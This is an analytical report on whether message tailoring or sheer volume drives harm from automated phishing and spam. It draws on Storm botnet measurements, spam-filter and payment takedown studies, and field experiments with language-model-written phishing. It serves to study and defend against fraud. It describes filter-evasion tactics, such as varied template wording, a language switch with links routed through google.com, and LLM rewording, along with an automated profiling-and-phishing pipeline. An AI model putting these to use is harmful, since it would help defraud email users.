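# Personalisation or volume: what drives harm from automated deception

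## What is being compared, and how harm is calculated

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message impersonates a trusted party, such as a bank or an employer, to get a click, a password or a payment. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions in its glossary, most of which combine a false identity with an attempt to acquire sensitive information. "Scam" is a broader word for deception aimed at money, and covers fake investments and invented romances as well as impersonation. Email is still the usual channel, but offenders also use text messages, social media and phone calls.

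In ordinary phishing, the sender sends the same or nearly the same text to a great many people. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person, using facts about them. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) write in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that attackers long had to choose between cheap, ineffective messages and expensive, effective ones. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent writing on request, have made that choice less stark because software can now do much of the research and writing. This raises the question of whether the harm from automated deception depends more on how well each message fits its target or on how many people receive one.

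*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of each extreme. The experiment was part of the regular phishing-awareness training at TU Braunschweig, a German university, and had 7,741 employees as recipients. For the generic extreme, the researchers adapted a familiar password-reset notice to the university's file-sharing service and assigned the same text to 2,166 people. For the tailored extreme, a senior security researcher spent five minutes reading public web pages about each of 100 employees and two minutes writing each email. Those 100 emails took about 11 hours and 40 minutes, whereas the password notice could have gone to ten times as many people with hardly any extra work.

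Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research drew the same distinction in economic terms in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost barely depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted if it takes effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker needs victims who are worth more than average to make up the difference.

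### Expected harm as a product

The path from sending to loss has five factors, and expected harm is their product:

H = N × d × r × s × L

- N is reach, the number of people to whom the sender addresses a message.
- d is the share of messages that arrive, past dead addresses and spam filters.
- r is the share of recipients who respond, by clicking, replying or calling.
- s is the share of responders who then lose something, for instance by paying or by typing in a working password.
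- L is the average loss per victim.

The product d × r × s is the conversion rate, the share of all messages sent that achieve what the sender wants. Published click rates do not always separate d from r. In the Braunschweig experiment, 65 people clicked on a generic email written by a language model, or 3.0 per cent of the messages sent and 3.7 per cent of those delivered.

In an invented example, a fraudster sends 100,000 messages and half arrive. Of the 50,000 recipients, 2 per cent (1,000 people) respond, and 5 per cent of those (50 people) lose money. At an average loss of $400, the harm is $20,000. With the other figures unchanged, sending 200,000 messages produces 100 victims and $40,000 of harm. So does rewriting the original 100,000 messages so that 4 per cent of recipients respond.

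Doubling any factor in the product doubles H, so the formula alone doesn't show whether harm depends more on reach or on tailoring. To claim that it depends more on one of them, we need evidence that this factor varies more between real campaigns or that attackers can raise it with less money or effort.

The equation gives one hint about how much each factor can vary, because the shares d, r and s cannot exceed 1, while N and L have no such limit. If 4 per cent of recipients already respond to a generic message, perfect tailoring could multiply responses by at most 25, whereas reach can grow a thousandfold. But a share that starts low enough has far more room to grow, and bulk spam can convert fewer than one message in ten million.

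*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates harm this way. It estimates yearly losses as the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. It modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI assistance, and used logarithms to divide the change in losses among the four factors. No single factor was the main driver across the nine models, and AI appeared to add both quantity and quality. The paper is better evidence for the method than for any conclusion about phishing, because its phishing estimates came from a language model playing the part of five cybersecurity experts and relied on scores from hacking benchmarks that do not test social engineering. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative.

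### Why the factors move together

The invented example doubled one factor and held the other four still, which real campaigns seldom permit. Take volume first. When the same wording, link or sender name turns up in thousands of inboxes, an email provider can match the copies and block the rest, so d tends to fall as N rises. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues exposed it to their attacks, but they note that the recurring sender names would have given a reliable signal once somebody looked for them. (In the main experiment they had whitelisted their own server, so its click rates leave filtering out altogether.)

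Detection also lowers s, because it changes what happens to people after they click. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed a year of mass phishing against one large financial-services firm. On average, defenders detected an attack nine hours after the first victim visited the fake page. Within two hours of detection, browser warnings had cut the attack's effectiveness by more than half. However, large attacks were not always stopped. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of victims, and some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months by evading the same defences.

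Tailoring reduces reach because it requires information about the target. Czybik and colleagues found public information for only 4,010 of the 7,741 employees, or 51.8 per cent. An attacker who tailored every message could not have targeted the other 48.2 per cent, so r × s × L would have had to be about 1.9 times as high to cause the same total harm. An attacker could avoid this limit by sending the generic text to everyone else. The limit may well be tighter outside universities, where fewer people have a staff page.

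Time also limits manual tailoring. At seven minutes per email, a person can produce about 340 in a 40-hour week. The automated version in the same experiment took roughly 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, and could have run on many at once. Automation may also help slightly more emails get past filters, which have less to match when every email is different.

### Tailoring, fluency, conversation and the choice of target

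*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) graded tailoring in four cumulative steps, according to the information a language model had when it wrote the pretext, the invented story that makes a request look legitimate. The first step included only the recipient's workplace. The second added name and job title, the third added job responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker's name and a shared project. A message that mentions only the employer is still close to generic, because it would suit any colleague equally well. The paper treated tailoring separately from persuasion strategies such as authority, urgency or reward, which can appear in a message with no personal detail.

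More information does not always make a message more convincing. The 180 working adults in that survey knew the emails were simulated and explained which ones had convinced them and why. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 109 were negative, often because a detail was wrong. For example, one participant received a message about lesson plans but does not write any. Tailoring can therefore lower r as well as raise it.

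Fluent writing is distinct from personalisation, although language models supply both. In Braunschweig, 3.7 per cent of delivered generic emails from a language model drew clicks, compared with 4.1 per cent of those from a human template. The comparison is rough because one email was a survey invitation and the other a password notice, but it gives no sign that machine-written prose raises clicks by itself. Other experiments change wording and personal detail together. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports clicks from 12 per cent of a control group and 54 per cent of people who received automated tailored emails. The control group had received standard scam emails, according to the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so some of the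 gap may come from better writing or a better story.

Specialists do not always agree on what separates spear phishing from generic phishing. The 2024 article by Heiding and colleagues presented an experiment with 112 participants as a sign that AI was making spear phishing cheaper. Czybik and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment under generic phishing because its emails were not personalised.

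**Live conversation** begins once the target has answered. A scam may open by sending everyone the same message, then adapt to each person's replies over days or weeks. It becomes highly personal without prior research because the victim supplies the facts. Conversation mainly affects s and L, which an experiment that stops at the first click does not measure.

**Choosing whom to attack** can change the harm even when the message stays the same. A fake invoice does more damage if it reaches someone who can authorise payments than if it reaches an intern. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats this choice as a classification problem, in which the attacker's false positives are people who take up effort and yield nothing. As viable victims become rarer in a population, the fraction of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops sharply. *Security,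 Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that criminals who live off ordinary internet users need either costs that scale or an efficient way of finding viable targets.

Ignoring this distinction can make tailoring look more effective than it is. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. Even if every other breach came from ordinary phishing, a spear-phishing email would be about 1,900 times as likely as an ordinary one to be linked to a breach. Personal detail probably explains at most a small part of that ratio. Senders of spear phishing pick organisations worth breaching, and they may persist where a mass sender would move on. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires a matched comparison, in which the same kind of people receive tailored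 and generic messages. Czybik and colleagues included one by sending generic emails to some of the employees who did have public information.

### From a click to a loss

In an awareness exercise, a click opens a page that explains the mistake. In a real attack, the visitor still has to type in a password or a card number, and many do not. From October 2018 to September 2019, Oest and colleagues recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages. At least 7.42 per cent of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This figure is a minimum for a single firm's customers, not a general value of s, but it does show that much still has to happen after a click before money is lost. A tailored message that triples clicks triples harm only if s and L stay the same. They might not, for example if the additional visitors are warier and leave at the login form.

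Some losses do not fall on the person who was deceived. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, notes in its overview of phishing that stolen passwords often precede ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The employer then bears the cost, and simple multiplication becomes misleading because one working login may be enough to get in. If each message independently has probability p of yielding such a login, the chance of getting at least one from N messages is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With an illustrative p of 2 per cent, 20 messages give a 33 per cent chance of entry. Doubling the number of messages raises the chance to 55 per cent, and doubling p instead raises it to 56 per cent. With 500 messages and p still at 2 per cent, the chance is already above 99.9 per cent, so neither more messages nor better tailoring can add much.

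Other harms have no natural price. Murray and colleagues mention psychological, reputational and physical damage, but count only dollars so that all their scenarios use the same unit. False beliefs are even harder to include. When a deceptive message is meant to change someone's mind about a vaccine or a candidate, N, d and r mean the same as before, and s becomes the share of responders whose belief shifts. But L would have to measure how much one person's mistaken belief matters, to that person and to everyone else, and there is no agreed way to add that to an amount of stolen money.

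## Reach: how mass spam was delivered and made money

The best measurement of what mass spam earns comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). A group of computer scientists in California took control of part of a criminal email operation and followed nearly 470 million unsolicited emails from the machines that sent them to the websites they advertised. They knew of no earlier well-documented conversion rate for spam. Outsiders could watch messages arrive, but only the spammers knew how many they had sent and how many people had bought something.

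### Inside the Storm botnet

A botnet is a network of ordinary computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners noticing. In the Storm botnet, a very small number of master servers supplied the text and address lists, worker machines sent the email, and proxy machines passed instructions from the servers to the workers and delivery reports back to the servers. The researchers ran eight infected machines as proxies in a contained environment, and 75,869 workers connected to them during the experiment. As instructions passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the spammers' links with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

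The researchers therefore sent no spam themselves. The same people would have received the same messages anyway, and those who clicked reached a site that could not infect their computers or take their card numbers. The method also kept the real text, address lists and timing, which a laboratory study would have struggled to reproduce.

The researchers tracked three campaigns. The Pharmacy emails advertised an online shop that mainly sold Viagra and similar drugs. The Postcard and April Fool emails told people that a friend had sent them a card or a joke, which they could see only by downloading some software. In the criminals' version that software was Storm, so these two campaigns recruited new machines for the botnet. The researchers' pharmacy worked like the original until checkout, where it returned an error, and they counted each visitor who reached that point as a sale. In the other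 two campaigns, a conversion meant downloading and running a harmless program, which sent one signal back.

Many visits came from automated programs that security companies run to follow the links in spam. Kanich and colleagues identified these programs by their behaviour, for instance when one internet address used links from several recipients' emails. The programs made 87 per cent of the page requests to the pharmacy site, and the figures below exclude those requests.

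| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per sale or infection | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |
| Share of visitors who converted | 0.27% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

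(Kanich and colleagues also give a lower April Fool total of 38.7 million emails, which would make its conversion rate about 4 per cent higher.)

The two malware campaigns, Postcard and April Fool, converted 47 and 70 times as often as the pharmacy campaign. Differences in click rates explain very little of that gap. Per message sent, Postcard drew 1.5 times as many visits as Pharmacy, and April Fool 2.2 times as many. But visitors to the malware pages were 31 times as likely to do what the criminals wanted as visitors to the pharmacy site. Downloading a free program is a much smaller step than spending about $100 on pills from a stranger. An experiment that measured only clicks would have missed most of the difference.

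### Where the messages went

Mail servers never accepted about three quarters of the emails, because the address was dead or the server refused the sender. Most of the rest probably ended up in spam folders. Kanich and colleagues could not measure this for all recipients, but they had added their own test accounts to the address lists. In those accounts, Gmail put about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy emails in the inbox. Yahoo let through fewer than 2 in 100,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 131 in 100,000.

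These rates are too low to explain the number of visitors. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, the pharmacy campaign would have put about 24,000 messages in inboxes, and 44 per cent of them would have had to produce a visit. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, although some may have clicked on messages in their spam folders. The delivery reports fit the first explanation. They showed many small email domains that each received little spam but had no effective defences, and together these domains served a substantial population.

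Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Most countries that responded strongly to pill adverts also responded strongly to fake postcards, so Kanich and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to filtering and user education, and much less to local interest in what the emails offered. A mass sender therefore had far more room to improve d (the share of messages that arrive) than the message's appeal. At Gmail, d could in principle have risen almost 15,000-fold.

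### What a million emails earned

The 28 attempted purchases totalled $2,731.88, an average of $98 each, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. Revenue was $7.86 per million emails sent, or about $33 per million accepted by a mail server. It was about $13 per million distinct addresses, which is closer to a measure per person contacted because many addresses received more than one email.

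The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 per cent of Storm's network, based on the share of workers that had connected to their proxies. Scaling up gives pharmacy sales for the whole network of about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, Storm would have made about $3.5 million in sales over a year.

That total is uncertain. It is based on only 28 sales, so chance alone leaves a 95 per cent range of roughly $2.3 million to $5.1 million. The 1.5 per cent is also an estimate, nobody actually paid, and a few weeks in the spring of 2008 may not have been typical. Repeat customers, though, would have added to the revenue. Kanich and colleagues call the extrapolation dangerous and strongly advise other researchers against reusing their conversion rates elsewhere. CCIED's *Spamalytics* page, the summary by the research centre that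 ran the project, gives the rounded figure of one sale per 12.5 million emails and includes a similar warning.

Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, ten times what a million of Storm's pharmacy emails brought in. The pharmacy's operators probably kept about half of each sale, so a spammer who paid for delivery would have needed a price 20 times lower to break even. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The botnet's owners most likely ran the campaign themselves, since its address lists closely resembled those of the malware campaigns, which only the owners had a reason to run. Their main expense would then have been the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers, and another million emails would have cost them almost nothing.

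Such a tiny conversion rate was tolerable because sending spam was cheap. A company that posted a million paper adverts at the time paid at least $250,000 and could expect about 21,500 responses. Storm's owners could accept 30 website visits per million emails, but their thin margins left them exposed to any defence that reduced delivery further.

### Filters and repeated text

Sending spam in volume gives defenders evidence they can use to block it. Blocklists record the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so that mail servers can refuse further mail from them. Of 40,864 Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders, typically four days earlier. Half of the rest were added within an hour and a half of receiving orders. Once machines were listed, most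 email domains accepted a smaller share of their messages, though the domains may also have begun filtering by the text.

A spammer therefore could not keep raising volume with the same machines. Storm needed a steady supply of new ones, so part of what its spam earned went into maintaining its reach. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the malware campaigns could provide between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

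Spammers turned to templates to get past filters that match repeated wording. Software fills the gaps in a fixed text with random characters or phrases from a list, so each email is slightly different.

Defenders can work out a spam template from the messages it generates. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) ran spam-sending software in a contained environment and compared its messages. About 1,000 samples were enough to identify which parts stayed fixed and which phrases filled the gaps, and a busy machine produced that many in minutes. In a test on four botnets, filters built from one infected machine's output missed less than 1 per cent of the spam from the other machines in most settings and 3.6 per cent in the worst. They blocked none of the legitimate email in the test collections.

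Such a filter works only against the campaign that produced the samples. A general filter can do badly when the wording is new. Pitsillidis and colleagues trained the open-source filter SpamAssassin on more than 1,000 recent spam emails, then tested it on 5,180 messages from the Waledac botnet. The filter gave 96 per cent of them a score of zero, meaning no sign of spam, because they contained none of the words it had learned to associate with spam.

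A commercial filter at the university did better against Waledac because it recognised the links. It caught all the spam from Waledac and from another botnet, Rustock, but only 7.5 per cent of the messages from a third, Gheg. The Gheg emails were pill adverts in German that contained nothing about the recipient, and their links passed through google.com. Changing the language and routing the links through google.com were enough to raise delivery past this filter from zero to more than 90 per cent, a larger gain than most tailoring could produce.

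Language models make this kind of variation easier, because they can reword an email for each recipient without any information about that person. The sender would get some of the delivery advantage of tailored emails while still mailing the whole address list. Researchers who compare individually written emails with one repeated text, and send both through a real filter, could therefore mistake the effect of varied wording for an effect of personal detail.

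Rewording spam does not hide the links in it. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Spamming Botnets*, grouped spam by patterns in its links and found 7,721 botnet campaigns, sent from about 340,000 machines, in three months of sampled Hotmail messages. Roughly three quarters of the spam contained a link. A sender who rewrites every sentence still needs somewhere to send victims, unless the scam only asks them to reply.

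More recently, almost all the emails in the Braunschweig experiment passed a commercial filter. But the experiment sent a few thousand messages to one organisation, which is weak evidence about a sender who writes to millions, because large providers then see far more similar messages to learn from. Text-message scams avoid email filters, although phone networks have their own. If the text contains a link, the scam still depends on a web page that defenders can block.

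### Takedowns and banks

Defenders can also attack the equipment behind the emails. Removing infected machines one at a time does little, because Storm's workers switched automatically to another proxy when theirs failed, and replacements were cheap. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) cites prices per thousand infected computers of about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. The few master servers were a more promising target, since the workers could not get instructions without them.

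Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily replace it. There were about 900 accredited registrars, a new domain could cost less than $1, and spammers had moved quickly after earlier crackdowns. Web hosting was just as easy to replace, because companies that tolerated criminal customers rented out virtual servers from $30 a month.

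Sellers who advertised through spam relied on a small number of banks. To accept a card payment, a seller needs an account with a bank that belongs to the Visa or MasterCard network. The researchers traced the payments for 76 of their orders to 13 banks. When the advertised goods are weighted by the volume of spam, three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of them, and one of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60 per cent. Opening a new account took days or weeks. When the researchers placed further orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

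The card networks and the owners of the copied brands soon tested this idea. Brand owners bought goods from the sites to find out which account received the money, then complained to the card network. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 groups of sellers over two years and compared 48 accounts that closed after a complaint with 185 that fell out of use without one. Sellers moved to a different bank in 69 per cent of cases after a complaint, compared with 45 per cent without one. They stopped taking successful orders in 21 per cent of cases after a complaint, hardly more than the 18 per cent without one.

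Complaints mostly forced sellers to move, which was expensive. Banks commonly held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who left under pressure could forfeit more than $1 million. Persistence also mattered. Brand owners pursued every new account that sellers of pirated software opened, and by late 2011 members of a Russian-language forum reported that all the software programmes had closed. One advertiser for the pharmacies complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but the pharmacies lasted longer than the software programmes.

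The surviving pharmacies screened their customers to try to keep investigators out. Some telephoned each new buyer, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. One advertiser said that only about 10 per cent of orders now went through. Screening didn't change how many people the spam reached, but it cut the share of responders who paid, so the sellers had to send more spam for the same income. In the later talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described a more efficient response, in which payment processors had begun to share lists of suspected test buyers so that they could refuse investigators while serving real customers.

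### The cost to everyone else

Spam also harms people who never respond to it, because they or their employers pay for filters and they spend time deleting what gets through. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of costs for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States.

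The revenue estimate is consistent with Storm's results. If spammers sent 120 billion messages a day, a figure Kanich and colleagues cite for 2008, $200 million a year comes to about $4.60 per million messages. But this is not an independent check, because Rao and Reiley relied on research by computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations.

The product H in the previous section excludes these costs because it counts losses only among people who respond. The costs come largely from reach. A spear-phishing email to one accountant may empty a company's bank account, but it does not force millions of other people to maintain filters. If total social cost is the measure of harm, mass sending looks considerably worse than a count of victims would suggest.

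### From selling pills to stealing money

Pill spam and phishing both need addresses, machines to send from and a way past the filters, so the evidence on blocklists and repeated text applies to both. The finding that a sender with very low costs can profit from a tiny conversion rate also seems to carry over to phishing. The conversion rate for pills is a poor guide to the rate for fraud, because people who bought pills knew that they were making a purchase and usually got something for their money. When Levchenko and colleagues ordered from one pharmacy advertised by spam, the parcel arrived ten days later.

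The Postcard and April Fool campaigns are closer to fraud, since they worked only if the recipient believed a lie. Their conversion rate was higher, but at $200 per thousand infected computers, the new machines would have sold for about $1 per million emails, less than the pills brought in. Storm's owners kept the machines for further use, so this price may understate their value.

A single fraud victim can lose much more than a spam pharmacy's customer spends. Suppose a phishing campaign drew as many visits as Postcard, about 46 per million emails. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42 per cent of visits led to fraud, which would mean about 3.4 victims. If each lost $400, the invented figure from the earlier example, the harm would be about $1,360 per million emails, more than 170 times the pharmacy's revenue. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines different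 campaigns from different decades. But it suggests that the poor returns from pill spam are no reason to dismiss mass fraud, even when most messages fail to arrive.

Phishing has less time to work than pharmacy spam. A tenth of the visits to Storm's pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email, and the real shop could still have served those customers. Most phishing pages would lose such late visitors, because detection took nine hours on average in Oest and colleagues' data. But most of the pharmacy's visitors came within a day, so a fast phishing campaign can still reach much of its audience.

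The banking bottleneck is the part of the spam business that carries over least to password theft and payment scams. A pharmacy needs an account that accepts cards month after month, and can lose it if too many customers complain. A thief doesn't need a merchant account to move money with a stolen password, or to persuade a victim to send a bank transfer, gift cards or cryptocurrency. Banks can still stop some of these payments, but they have to catch them as they leave the victim's account or in the accounts that receive them, so closing three merchant banks would not be enough.

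## Does tailoring raise click rates?

Tailored phishing emails got more clicks than generic ones in each of the main field experiments, but the reported advantage ranges from less than twice as many clicks to almost five times as many. Much of that range comes from which generic email the researchers chose and who received it. A careful personal message easily beats crude spam, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence about the effect of the personal details.

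### The Braunschweig experiment

The largest test is the experiment by Czybik and colleagues on 7,741 people at TU Braunschweig. It used two generic emails. One was a password notice that closely resembled messages from the university's earlier awareness training. The other, which the researchers chose from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, was an invitation to a survey about internal communications. A researcher tailored 100 emails by hand, and software tailored another 3,310.

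The software started with only an email address. It searched the web for that address, and language models summarised the results in a profile of the person, chose the most suitable of several invented senders, and wrote the message. Most of these emails were academic, such as conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements. The researcher who wrote emails by hand used the same invented senders and the same kind of public information.

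The researchers ran all the models in this process on their own hardware, because the university's privacy rules required it and a real attacker might also want to avoid commercial services. This limited them to small models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In a brief trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

The employees knew that an exercise was coming. A week before the first email, the university sent them links to training material and told them to delete suspicious messages without clicking. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, and they treat their click rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the rates themselves, but the warning could have raised or lowered the ratio of the tailored click rate to the generic one. If it mainly reminded people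 of the password notices they had seen in training, it would have made tailoring look more effective than it is.

With the spam filter bypassed, the headline click rates were 3.9 per cent for generic emails, 10.0 per cent for AI-tailored emails and 24.2 per cent (24 of 99) for hand-tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that AI tailoring "almost triples the click rate".

The 10.0 per cent click rate for AI-tailored emails is a share of emails sent, while the 3.9 per cent is a share of emails delivered. As a share of delivered emails, the AI-tailored rate is 10.4 per cent. The paper also gives a more exact ratio of 2.74, which matches the counts only if the tailored group includes the 24 clicks on hand-written emails. For AI-tailored emails alone, the ratio is 2.6.

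### Comparing people who could have received either email

The larger problem is that the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. Every tailored email went to someone with public information online, but 85 per cent of the 3,653 generic emails that arrived went to people without any.

Czybik and colleagues anticipated this by randomly choosing 600 people who did have public information and sending them generic emails instead. Half got the survey invitation and half got the password notice. The paper's main comparison does not treat this group separately, but an appendix lists its clicks. Each interval in the table below shows roughly which true click rates are compatible with the sample.

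| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public information | Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9–33.5% |
| With public information | Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| With public information | Generic, written by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 4.4–10.5% |
| With public information | Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 3.0–8.1% |
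| Without public information | Generic, written by AI | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% | 2.4–4.2% |
| Without public information | Generic, written by a person | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% | 3.1–5.0% |

Among people with public information, 5.9 per cent clicked on a generic email (32 of 547), compared with 3.6 per cent of people without it. One likely reason is that people with a staff page use their university mailbox more. Generic emails to people without public information also bounced more often, which suggests that this group included more abandoned accounts. Some of the emails that did arrive may have gone to mailboxes that nobody reads.

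When both groups had the same kind of recipient, AI-tailored emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often as generic ones (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.52). The headline ratio of nearly three is above that interval, and about a third of it came from differences in who received the generic emails. Tailoring still had a real effect, since the interval excludes 1.

The comparison is less certain when each generic email is considered separately. AI-tailored messages got 2.1 times as many clicks as the password notice (interval 1.2 to 3.5) and 1.5 times as many as the survey invitation (0.96 to 2.4). The second interval just includes 1, so the data don't quite rule out that a decent generic email from a language model does as well as a tailored one. Counting clicks per email sent raises the pooled ratio slightly, to 1.9, because the survey invitation arrived less often than the tailored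 emails. The paper does not explain this difference.

Hand tailoring did much better, with a click rate 4.1 times the generic rate among comparable people (interval 2.6 to 6.7). One person wrote these emails, spending seven minutes on each, and a stronger model or a more patient writer might do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this result is an upper bound on what better models might achieve, as Czybik and colleagues claim.

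The click rates observed in the matched figures imply that generic emails to the university's entire staff would have produced about 326 clicks. Tailored emails to only the 4,010 people with public information would have produced about 400. Sending those people tailored emails and everyone else the generic text would have produced about 512, or 57 per cent more than generic emails alone. This overall gain is smaller than the gain per tailored message because staff without public information would still receive the generic email.

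### Topic, wording and model

Even the matched comparison does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also differed in subject. An academic who ignores a password notice might open an invitation to a conference in their field even if it did not mention their own work. Czybik and colleagues did not send a generic conference invitation, so the ratio of 1.8 combines the effects of personal details and a more attractive subject.

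The tailored and generic emails also came from different models, which probably put the tailored ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the generic survey invitation, and the researchers chose the best of its three drafts. Smaller models wrote the tailored emails, and people checked those only for inappropriate content and dropped four. Using a stronger model for the tailored emails might have widened the gap.

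These two biases point in opposite directions, and the experiment gives no way to measure either. The figure of 1.8 is best read as a comparison of one realistic setup (a small model, public web pages and academic topics) with two ordinary generic emails.

### Why more information produced fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups according to the length of their generated profiles. Tailored emails got clicks from 12.7 per cent of the group with the shortest profiles, 12.1 per cent of the middle group and 6.3 per cent of the group with the longest.

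The click rates for generic emails give little support to the idea that people with long profiles are more careful. In each of the groups with the shortest and longest profiles, 10 of 183 people (5.5 per cent) clicked on a generic email. Tailoring thus multiplied clicks by about 2.3 for people with short profiles and by about 1.2 for people with long ones. With so few generic clicks, the second ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2, but tailoring seems to have raised clicks only a little among the people the software knew most about.

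Czybik and colleagues favour the explanation that the models used long profiles badly. The researchers compared the words in the source material, the profile and the finished email. When the models had little information, they tended to repeat it. When they had more, they paraphrased and strayed from it. Among emails written from the longest profiles, 70 per cent had almost no overlap with the profile's main words, compared with 65 per cent for short profiles and 62 per cent for medium ones.

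Those differences seem too small to explain a halving of the click rate. Emails used a median of 17 per cent of the profile's words for the longest profiles and 18 per cent for the others. Shared vocabulary is also a crude measure of how personal an email feels, since one well-chosen project name may matter more than a dozen other repeated words.

Two other explanations fit the data. The software sometimes combined details from people with similar names, and a longer profile has more room for such mistakes. Senior academics also tend to have long profiles, and may receive so many unsolicited conference invitations that another has little appeal, even if it matches their field. That would lower clicks on the tailored emails without affecting clicks on a password notice.

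More data about a target did not make these models more persuasive. A better model might use only the helpful facts, as a human writer would.

### A small experiment with much larger numbers

The most common figures in discussions of AI phishing come from a much smaller experiment. Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups. Adapted spam got clicks from 12 per cent of its group, fully automated tailored emails from 54 per cent, an email by human experts from 54 per cent, and AI-tailored emails that people had checked and sometimes edited from 56 per cent. The paper came out in February 2026, but its tailored emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

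With about 25 people per group, each click rate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval is about 4 to 29 per cent for the adapted spam and 36 to 71 per cent for the fully automated emails. These intervals do not overlap, so the AI emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam. The rates for AI and human experts were nearly identical, but the groups are too small to establish that the two are equally effective.

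The spam is a weak baseline for measuring the effect of personalisation. It offered a research workshop that required payment, and the researchers had toned down its text until email providers stopped blocking it.

The human experts' email is a better guide to what personalisation adds, because the experts did not write a separate one for each person. All 24 recipients got the same invitation to apply for a cross-disciplinary research project at a well-known university, with their own name inserted. This nearly generic message did as well as emails an AI wrote about each person's interests and projects. But the invitation suited almost everyone in the group, and Heiding and colleagues expect it would fail with a more varied audience.

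A formatting mistake makes even that comparison shaky. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally extended through the rest of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received correctly formatted ones. The difference may well be due to chance, but it shows how easily a few people can shift the result.

The way participants were recruited probably raised all the click rates. They had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and had supplied their university and field of study for that purpose, so an email about their field was roughly what they expected. The employees in Braunschweig expected phishing, which may explain much of the gap between 54 and 10 per cent.

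The same information made the targets easier to research. The AI tool gathered accurate and sufficient information on 88 per cent of them and identified the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases. An attacker who knew only a target's name would make more mistakes if the name was common.

Adaptive Security, a security-training vendor, has since misread the comparison. Its web page *AI Phishing vs Traditional Phishing* contrasts a 54 per cent click rate for AI-generated emails with 12 per cent for "traditional, human-crafted phishing". Those figures appear to come from an experiment that also tested emails written by human experts, which matched the AI's 54 per cent.

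### When a personal detail helps

Click rates do not show why a personal detail works or fails. The survey by Francia and colleagues offers some clues, because its 180 participants rated emails written by GPT-4o and also chose what they would do with each one. They gave 1,436 usable ratings.

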